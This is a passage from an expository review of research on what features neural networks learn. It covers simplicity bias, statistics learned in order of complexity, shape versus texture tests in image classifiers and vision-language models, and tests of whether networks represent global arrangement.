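More data can sometimes overcome the bias. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing a dataset into a description of the model plus a description of whatever the model fails to predict. If a complex feature lowers the loss by 0.1 nats per image but takes 1,000 more nats to describe, using it shortens the total only when there are more than 10,000 images. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple to complex features in the same sequence as an ideal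 compressor. But gradient descent does not always find the shortest description. The networks in the experiment by Shah and colleagues had enough examples to learn the complex features on their own, and still did not use them.

### Simple statistics before complex ones

A network can also learn simple features before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that image classifiers begin as essentially linear classifiers and become more complex during training. Later studies looked at which properties of the data cause this. The simplest statistics of an image collection are the mean value of each pixel and the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels.

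In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained copies of one network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and on three imitations of them, then tested every copy on real photographs. The crudest imitation had the correct means and covariances for each class, but its images were otherwise random. The copy trained on it was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps, so the gains in accuracy during those steps required only means and covariances. With the two more realistic imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a vision transformer and in a network already trained on ImageNet.

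In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the design by training on real photographs and testing on altered ones. They edited images from one class to have the means and covariances of another. After about 1,000 steps, one network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they now had, compared with 10% for guessing. This sensitivity faded as training continued.

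For text, the counterparts of these statistics are the frequencies of single words and of sequences of two or more words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models on artificial text that matched real text only in these frequencies. During training, the loss reached its first low point on text with the right single-word frequencies before it did on text with the right pair frequencies. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found a similar progression in networks that generate data by removing noise.

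### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two reasons why a network might use a feature: its predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and its availability, or how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated examples from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a less predictive "shortcut", and spread both across 100 inputs. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution by a constant. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did.

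When a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right 85% of the time, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut if its contribution was 64 times as large. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. This is compatible with the results of Saxe and colleagues, whose linear networks learned features at different times but lost none unless there were too few hidden units. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for an approximation to very wide two-layer networks, that networks using rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero) favour the more available of two equally predictive features, while linear networks do not.

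In images, size can make a feature available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and a standard classifier relied too much on the larger object even when its colour was less predictive. They found a similar bias in photographs of birds. As the background became more predictive of the type of bird, accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the bias.

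Availability is harder to isolate outside such controlled designs. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability increases with its correlation with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. Learning order also does not explain every preference. In *Representation biases* (2025), networks represented an easy feature more strongly than a hard one, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

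### How a representation becomes abstract

Features can also change form during training. For instance, a network might at first represent the difference between squares and circles one way for red objects and another way for blue ones, and later represent it the same way for both. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call this process abstraction and find exact solutions for it.

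Take the hidden layer's average activity for each of the four kinds of object. Subtracting the average for red circles from the average for red squares gives a vector u_red, and doing the same for blue objects gives u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so a probe trained to distinguish red squares from red circles should also work on blue objects if the activity is not too noisy. A score of 0 means the vectors are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

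Two modes determine the score. The shape mode, with strength S, is the difference between squares and circles that both colours share. The interaction mode, with strength X, distinguishes red squares and blue circles from the other two kinds. In the symmetrical case that Yang and colleagues study, α = (S − X)/(S + X). Each mode's strength λ grows separately and, in suitable units, follows

dλ/dt = kλ/(1 + λ)²

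where k is proportional to the mode's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the correct outputs.

When λ is large, the right-hand side is close to k/λ, so λ grows roughly as the square root of 2kt. The starting value no longer matters, and X/S approaches √r, where r is the interaction mode's k divided by the shape mode's k. The final score is therefore

α_final = (1 − √r)/(1 + √r)

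r depends only on the inputs and the correct outputs, so the dataset determines the final score. If the interaction mode is half as strong as the shape mode in both the inputs and the outputs, r is 1/4 and the final score is 1/3. If the outputs give the shape and colour of each object separately, they contain no interaction, so r is zero and the final score is 1.

The scale of the initial weights affects how the score reaches that value. While λ is small, growth is exponential, and the shape mode grows faster if its k is larger. Smaller initial weights prolong this phase and so raise the score's peak. With r = 1/4, solving the equation gives a peak of about 0.65 if both modes start at 0.1, and 0.996 if both start at 0.0001. In either case, the score then falls towards 1/3. Smaller initial weights also keep the score near 1 for longer, so training may stop before it falls, in which case the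 representation will look permanently abstract.

The minimal model uses a linear network with only two yes-or-no concepts and four equally common classes, and it assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Its modes grow independently, so gradient starvation cannot occur. Nonlinearity changes some conclusions. In very wide ReLU networks, outputs without an interaction no longer guarantee a final score of 1, and the inputs matter more. Yang and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on images of coloured solids, and two predictions held qualitatively. Larger initial weights lowered the peak, and deeper networks ended with higher scores.

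A high score means only that the network encodes the concept in the same way in different contexts. The network may not use the concept, and the concept need not be coarse, since the colour of a cat's fur could score as highly as its outline.

### Whether "simple" means low-level

Whether a simple feature is fine or coarse depends on the data. In experiments by Belrose and colleagues, the simple feature was the fine detail. In one type of edit, they changed the values of individual pixels to match those typical of another class, while leaving the relations between pixels largely intact. A Pekinese dog given the pixel values of the goldfish class has redder fur but is still recognizably a dog. On collections of smaller photographs, networks between about 16 and 4,000 steps into training tended to assign these edited images to the class that matched their new pixel values. The networks learned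 to rely on the arrangement of the pixels later.

In data with nested categories, the simple feature is the broad division. Suppose a linear network learns the properties of a sparrow, a trout, a daisy and an oak. One property is +1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. Another is +1 for the sparrow, −1 for the trout and 0 for the plants. A mode's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared values, which is 2 for animals versus plants and about 1.4 for sparrow versus trout. The network therefore learns the broad division first. Saxe and colleagues used a larger version with 32 items at the ends of a branching tree. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) used the same mechanism to model how children learn to distinguish finer categories within broad ones.

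Simplicity bias therefore favours whatever features are strong in the data and easy for the network to extract, and the scale of these features can differ between datasets. They may be the colour of single pixels in one dataset and the broadest category in another.

### Whether larger models learn in the same order

The order in which networks learn features seems to change little with network size, at least over the range tested. Belrose and colleagues found that size had a very small effect on the learning curves of image classifiers. Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters also learned single-word frequencies before word-pair frequencies.

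In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine language models, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks during training. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The orders in which the models reached it had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and extracting facts from a passage. Multistep arithmetic was among the last tasks they learned. Tasks that combined several skills usually came after the skills they required. The agreement disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score, so the shared order may partly reflect how hard it is to do each task well at all. The largest of these models is much smaller than the 175-billion-parameter model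 in the addition test.

Model size may affect the consequences of learning something first more than it affects the order of learning. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) compared models of the same size that began training on either the target data or dissimilar data. Starting on dissimilar data did lasting harm to small models, even though they had enough capacity to learn the target data. The harm fell sharply as models grew. But the preference for simplicity does not necessarily weaken with size. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), a larger forecasting model chose the simpler continuation of a series more consistently than smaller ones did.

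## Shape or texture in image classifiers

In the two-cue example, we could work out which cue a network would follow because we had chosen how reliable each one was. We can't read the reliability of each cue off real photographs, so researchers test trained networks on altered images. Since 2018, they have used a series of these tests to argue over whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture, and they designed most of the tests to correct a flaw in an earlier one.

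### The cue-conflict test

Many researchers used to assume that convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared this idea with the alternative that networks mainly recognise surface patterns. They defined texture as a pattern with the same statistics throughout a region, such as fur or a crowd of bottles, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline.

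The researchers first removed texture from the images. Networks recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much less accurately than people did, but this was weak evidence that they relied on texture, because a network trained on photographs often does badly on any unfamiliar kind of image. The researchers then made images that looked more like photographs, in which shape and texture pointed to different answers.

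The study used 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, truck and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. All four networks tested recognised all of these pictures. A style-transfer program combined the pictures in pairs. It adjusts an image's pixels until a separate trained network responds to the image's layout as it does to the layout of one picture, such as a cat, and the correlations between the network's features match those for the other picture, such as an elephant's skin. The program made five images for each of the 256 pairings of categories, or 1,280 images. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

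Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The networks classified the same images. The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of images that the person or network assigned to the shape's category, and n_t is the number assigned to the texture's category. Other answers are not counted. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and report the textures, still showed a substantial shape bias.

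To find out whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to rely on either shape or texture. Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs does not require much information about shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the correct label in its top five answers for 70% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% of stylised ones.

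The paper also argued that a stronger shape bias makes networks more accurate and robust. The network trained only on stylised images was more robust than a standard network to most distortions in one set of tests, including noise and low contrast, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs gave 76.7%, and the resulting network was also a better starting point for locating objects in images. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured the fine-tuned network's shape bias at 22.9%, against 22.2% for a standard ResNet-50, so a preference for shape on the cue-conflict test does not explain its higher accuracy.

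### Training data and augmentation

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of the texture bias. They first tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One of their datasets used large letters built from small copies of another letter, making scale the only difference between "shape" and "texture". Networks trained to name the large letter became at least as accurate as those trained to name the small ones, so the architecture had not prevented them from learning shape.

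Ordinary training procedures affect how much a classifier relies on shape or texture. Engineers usually train on random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of it. Such a crop might show an animal's fur but not its outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue and leaves texture nearly as reliable. When Hermann and colleagues cropped every photograph around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

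They could also make texture less reliable. They started again from the standard network and added one change at a time. Distorting the colours of training images raised the shape bias to 25.8%, blurring them raised it to 30.7%, and adding noise raised it to 36.1%. Keeping at least 64% of the photograph in every crop raised it to 48.7%, and applying the alterations more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2%.

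The counts behind these percentages confirm that the network changed its answers. The standard network chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture's category for 48.4%, while the final network chose the shape's for 38.3% and the texture's for 23.3%. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Texture is therefore the better level of description for classifying new photographs from the same source, but shape generalizes better to drawings.

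Other changes had smaller effects. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets the network weigh positions according to their content, left the shape bias at about 20%. SimCLR, a method that trains without labels, gave 37.0%, but a classifier trained with labels and the same image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to have mattered more than the absence of labels.

The standard networks retained information about shape. Probes that Hermann and colleagues trained on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 identified an image's shape category with 66.2% accuracy and its texture category with 80.9%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In AlexNet, an older network, probes identified shape more accurately than texture. Both networks classified images by shape far less often than the information they encoded would have allowed.

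Outside ImageNet, training data also affects how much networks rely on shape. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) studied networks that label each part of a near-infrared driving scene. Networks trained on real images relied more on shape than networks of the same design did when trained on synthetic images.

### What a ratio can hide

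Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't measure how often a network names either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20%. The score can also rise without any improvement in recognising shape, because n_t falls when a network gets worse at recognising texture.

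The scoring also hides failures. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, but the cue-conflict test considers only those in its 16 categories. If a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, the test discards "rabbit" and records "cat". With this restriction, Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30%, on average. When they allowed every label, the figures fell to 4% and 21%, so the networks' first choice was usually neither the shape nor the texture.

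People had trouble with the images too. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2018 that many of them seemed hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked for both the shape and the texture, people got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures. An elephant's texture can cover a keyboard so completely that the keyboard can't be seen. In other images, contours from the texture picture survive the transfer, so the "texture" also contains shape.

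Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To make a shape image, a program cuts out the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it takes patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

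The score allows every label and gives partial credit. If the correct label is the network's r-th choice, the network earns 1/r, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average over all N images of that kind:

sensitivity = (1/N) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

A first choice earns 1, a second choice 0.5 and a hundredth choice 0.01. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which is almost even. The results for four versions of ResNet-50 show how far the two tests can diverge:

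| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias in the cue-conflict test | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Longer, with mixed and altered images | 21% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| Ordinary and stylised images together | 37% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.429 | 0.503 |

The second recipe, which blends pairs of training images among other alterations, greatly improved the recognition of shape, but the measure of shape bias did not reflect this improvement. Training on adversarial examples more than tripled the shape bias while making the network less sensitive to both shape and texture.

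Kim and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Among convolutional networks of different designs, those whose units receive input from a larger area of the image were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. The rank correlations were above 0.9, but the networks also differed in other ways.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its shape and texture scores come from different categories, so a tie between them partly reflects how hard the chosen categories, such as hourglasses and strawberries, are to recognize. With less distinctive categories, most of the expected effects of training were no longer statistically significant. Kim and colleagues also judged their benchmark partly by whether training methods meant to promote shape raised its shape score, so they can't treat that result as independent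 evidence that the methods work. Finally, white contours on black are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, which is the same problem that led to the cue-conflict images.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network may follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree, yet still classify images well without texture. The combined classifier in the two-cue example always follows texture in a conflict, so its shape bias is zero. But if texture is removed from every image, the classifier uses shape instead, and its accuracy drops only from 98% to 95%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes preference, which is the cue a network follows in a conflict, from reliance, which is how much its accuracy depends on having a cue.

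They also objected to details of the original experiment. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. The transferred patterns included colour and pieces of contour. People answered by clicking small icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their suppression test starts from 800 ordinary photographs in the same 16 categories. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. To suppress global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which keeps many parts intact but moves them around. A 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too, and this was their test of local shape. Converting the image to grey removed colour. Twenty people also took the test, this time choosing from written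 category names. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Without colour | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 92% | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 95% | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 98% | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy without texture as without global shape, and far more when local shape was broken up. The gap between the network and people was also widest for local shape. CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions, showed a pattern of losses very close to people's. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence.

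The cue-conflict test compares texture with overall shape, and local shape falls between the two. A cat's ear, for example, is larger than the pattern of its fur but smaller than its outline. A network that recognises parts such as ears, wheels and handles could therefore look texture-biased in one test and shape-biased in another, depending on whether each test counts those parts as texture or shape.

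Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% with full shuffling. The edges alone therefore caused about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 91% and 35%, so the edges explain much less of its loss. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the edges do not explain the result, which is mostly right.

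The suppression test can be used on images for which a conflict between shape and texture would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical collections and five satellite ones. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, which helps to identify stained tissue and skin conditions, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The effect of removing texture varied from one medical collection to another. The satellite networks depended heavily on texture and also lost accuracy without colour. Texture is arguably the right level of description for a satellite image of farmland, because a field differs from a residential district largely in its repeated pattern. Removing texture or colour did less harm when the satellite networks were first trained on ImageNet, so training on one dataset can affect which features a network relies on in another.

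### Matching the damage

A larger loss of accuracy proves greater reliance on the feature removed only if the two alterations damage the images equally. In the test by Burgert and colleagues, they did not do so for people, who kept 98% of their accuracy after the texture filter and 76% after the fine shuffle. Some of the network's much larger loss from shuffling might therefore have occurred because the shuffled images had less left to recognise.

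Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both alterations on one scale by measuring how much each makes categories harder to tell apart. They argued that measuring the change in pixels or edges is not enough. For example, sliding a photograph five pixels to the side sharply lowers scores that compare edges position by position, but the object remains just as recognisable.

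The procedure begins by converting every image into a list of handcrafted features, which record how strongly brightness and colour vary at different scales in 21 regions of the image. From 800 unaltered photographs in 16 categories, a standard statistical method then finds up to 15 combinations of these features that best separate the categories. Each image becomes a point z in that space. The separability J compares the spread between categories with the spread within them:

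J = Σₖ nₖ |mₖ − m|² / Σₖ Σᵢ |zᵢ − mₖ|²

Here nₖ is the number of images in category k, mₖ is their average position and m is the average over all images. In the denominator, i runs over the images in category k. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The Semantic Degradation Index is the proportion of separability that an alteration removes:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(clean)

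Suppose, for example, that two cats lie at 4 and 6 in one dimension and two dogs at −4 and −6. The category averages are 5 and −5, so J = 100/4 = 25. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to −2 and −4, J falls to 36/4 = 9 and the index is 0.64. The sign of the number still separates the cats from the dogs perfectly. The index measures how much the distance between the categories shrinks relative to their spread, and it can be large even when the categories remain easy to tell apart.

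Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which smoothly warps the image. They varied the strength of both and compared how much accuracy networks kept at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

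Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the matching. They replaced shuffling with warping, which creates no straight edges and keeps neighbouring regions together. At one representative setting of each alteration, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Four of the five networks lost more from blur at those settings, while EfficientNet lost more from distortion. The new alterations may therefore explain the reversal as much as the index does.

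Blur is also an imperfect way to remove texture, because it weakens edges. At the same representative setting, one measure of shape fell to 57% of its original value, so part of the networks' drop in performance under blur could come from missing contours. The bilateral filter in the earlier test preserved edges better but left more texture.

Another weakness of the index is that it relies on handcrafted features. Two alterations that damage those features equally may differ in how much they damage the features that a trained network or a person uses. Jiang and colleagues also found the separating combinations using the same 800 photographs that they then altered. The method could use up to 512 components of the features, so some of the separation in the clean images probably comes from chance patterns in that set. Almost any alteration would disrupt such patterns and raise the index. Other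 measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but matching the alterations by human accuracy, or by features learned from different photographs, would be a stronger check.

In the same experiments, at the representative settings, five vision transformers kept an average of about 84% of their accuracy under both alterations, while the convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. It is unclear whether the architecture explains this difference, because in the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, a standard vision transformer had almost the same profile as a ResNet-50 with modern training.

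### Vision-language models

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so that people can ask it questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on a range of these models from 2023 and 2024 in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). When the models picked an answer from a list, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. This is well above the 22% for a standard ResNet-50 but far below the 96% for people.

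Much of that shape bias probably comes from the encoder. CLIP, the basis of many of these encoders, had a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of eleven models with its encoder and found a statistically significant difference in shape bias for only four. Two of the four had a stronger shape bias than their encoder, and two had a weaker one.

Gavrikov and colleagues could also lower the shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% by changing only the prompt, without much effect on accuracy. The encoder evidently passes on both shape and texture, and the prompt helps determine which one the answer reflects. A single shape-bias score for such a model therefore describes its response to one prompt.

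Image models can learn to prefer shape with or without language in their training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance during training moved image encoders from texture towards shape on a new set of conflict images. On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape both in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, and in DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Only one of the three OpenCLIP models had shown such a preference on the original cue-conflict test.

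Newer vision-language models can still lose a lot of accuracy without surface detail. *BareBones* (2026) tested several on full-colour pictures and on silhouettes of the same subjects. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79% in colour to 49% on silhouettes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 23%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65% to 53%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate in colour, so their colour scores did not predict the large gap between them on silhouettes. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

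A silhouette removes colour and every contour inside the outline as well as texture, so the test doesn't show that missing texture caused the whole loss of accuracy. No model correctly named a single silhouette for 137 of the 200 bird species, but many of those silhouettes may contain too little information for people to identify them either, since related birds can differ mainly in their plumage.

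### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

The cue-conflict test measures preference, suppression tests measure reliance, and REFINED-BIAS measures sensitivity, or how well a network recognises a cue presented alone. These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network. The combined classifier from the two-cue example might look texture-biased on the cue-conflict test, nearly unaffected by the loss of either cue on suppression tests, and equally good with both cues on REFINED-BIAS.

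The results for a standard ResNet-50 are therefore less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest. It usually classifies conflict images by texture rather than shape, recognises isolated shapes and textures about equally well, and depends heavily on intact local parts. The two suppression studies do conflict, because both measure reliance but rank shape and texture in opposite orders. Neither ranking is secure until researchers agree on alterations that do comparable damage.

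Convolutional networks use both shape and texture. Probes can read shape from the networks' activity, the networks often classify images correctly from shape alone, and their accuracy drops sharply when local shape is broken up. Filtering out texture reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, and blurring reduced it more.

The best-supported conclusion is that a preference for texture comes from particular data and training methods and is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. Changing the training images or procedure, but not the architecture, raised ResNet-50's shape bias from about 20% to 81% and its sensitivity to shape from 0.56 to 0.83, and more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shape was missing. Jiang and colleagues did not vary training in this way, but their results do not conflict with this conclusion.

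People and standard convolutional networks also differ wherever researchers tested both on the same altered images. People prefer shape more strongly and lose less accuracy when either cue is missing. Some newer networks keep nearly as much accuracy as people in the suppression test, but they could do this by recognising separate parts without checking how the parts fit together.

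## Global arrangement and category structure in vision models

A network could recognise a cat from its ears, eyes and whiskers without representing how they are arranged. It could also tell every breed of cat apart without representing that cats are more like dogs than like ferns. Tests that pit shape against texture do not reveal either gap, because an ear has the same shape wherever it sits, and a preference for shape does not determine how a network relates categories to one another.

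### Recognition without arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that ignore arrangement by design, to see how well they would do. These BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that see a photograph 224 pixels wide only through small squares, which are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. For each square, the network computes a score for every ImageNet class. The evidence for class c is the average over all P squares:

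evidence(c) = (1/P) × (e₁(c) + e₂(c) + … + e_P(c))

A BagNet averages the evidence from squares of an image, so its classification depends on which squares the image contains and not on where they are. An image of five loose wheels would therefore give it more evidence of a bicycle than an image of a whole bicycle.

With 33-pixel squares, the correct label was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel squares the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet. Because every square has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could see which squares contributed most. For the tench, a large fish, these squares often showed fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to pose with a tench by holding it up.

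Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work in a similar way by masking several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the sum of the separate effects was further from the joint effect, so the effect of one part depends more on the others.

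VGG-16 also kept most of its accuracy (79.4%, down from 90.1%) on images that a texture program had scrambled so much that people found many of them very hard to recognise. But the program works by matching correlations between the features of a VGG network, so it preserves much of what VGG-16 responds to, and it does not work for ResNets. The BagNet results are better evidence about ImageNet than about the networks trained on it. Local patches are enough for most of the task, so the loss puts little pressure on a network to represent arrangement.

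Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had already tested a related suspicion, that networks rely on statistics of the image surface. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). One filter removed the high frequencies. Another deleted about a tenth of the waves at random, using the same selection for every image. By their own inspection, the objects remained easy for people to recognise. They trained a 200-layer network on each version of the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on all three, with these error rates:

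| Training images | Unaltered test images | Low frequencies only | Random tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random tenth removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on randomly filtered images had the largest gap, 28 percentage points, and a 92-layer network had almost the same gap. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was about 8 points. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gaps, but Jo and Bengio doubted that it had taught the network anything more abstract, because some new filter might produce a new gap.

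However, these error rates do not establish what the networks represent. A network that represents the arrangement of an object's parts could still fail on a filtered image if the filter disrupted its detection of the parts. Testing for arrangement alone requires pairs of images that have the same parts in different arrangements.

### The visual-anagram test

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images in which the same 16 square pieces form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and another animal, such as an elephant, in the other.

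A diffusion model produced the pictures by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model estimates what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. A program then rearranges the picture's pieces, which lie in a four-by-four grid, and the model estimates what to remove to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program moves this second estimate back into the original arrangement, combines it with the first and updates the picture. After many steps, the same pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The test has 72 pairs made from nine kinds of animal, all in the same black paint texture on a grey background.

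A network classifies each picture separately as one of the nine animals. Its configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score about 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9). A network that responded only to the set of pieces would give the same answer for both pictures, so it would score zero even if it got one picture right in every pair. Even a network that responds to arrangement would score only 25% if it classified half the pictures correctly, independently of one another.

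Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. ResNet-50 named both animals in 16.7% of pairs, and ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer trained on labelled photographs, did so in 23.6%. SigLIP, which used a transformer of the same size but was trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Versions of DINOv2, which learns without captions, also scored near the top, so captions are not essential for a high score. The best networks came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

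Shape bias predicts this ability only moderately. Its correlation with the configural shape score was 0.64, so the two measures share about 41% of their variance. Training on stylised images or adversarial examples raises shape bias but had little effect on the configural shape score. A network can presumably learn to prefer contours over textures such as fur while still recognising the contours piece by piece. Doshi and colleagues also raised the measured shape bias of unchanged networks by removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images. The increase was about as large as that from stylised training.

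A network might recognise the animal from the edges where pieces meet alone, because these differ between the two pictures in a pair. BagNet squares can straddle two pieces, but the three versions named both animals in only one, two and four of the 72 pairs. That is at or near chance, so very small features along the edges are not enough. The result does not rule out larger features, because the widest BagNet square is 33 pixels across and each piece is 64. A network could still name the animal by recognising a head that spans two pieces, without relating the head to the legs.

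The small number of pairs seems not to have distorted the ranking. When Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. Networks with high scores also handled noisy images better and depended less on the background, and the configural shape score predicted both abilities better than shape bias did. These correlations come from networks that differ in age, size and training data, so they do not prove that representing arrangement causes the other strengths.

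### Connections between distant patches

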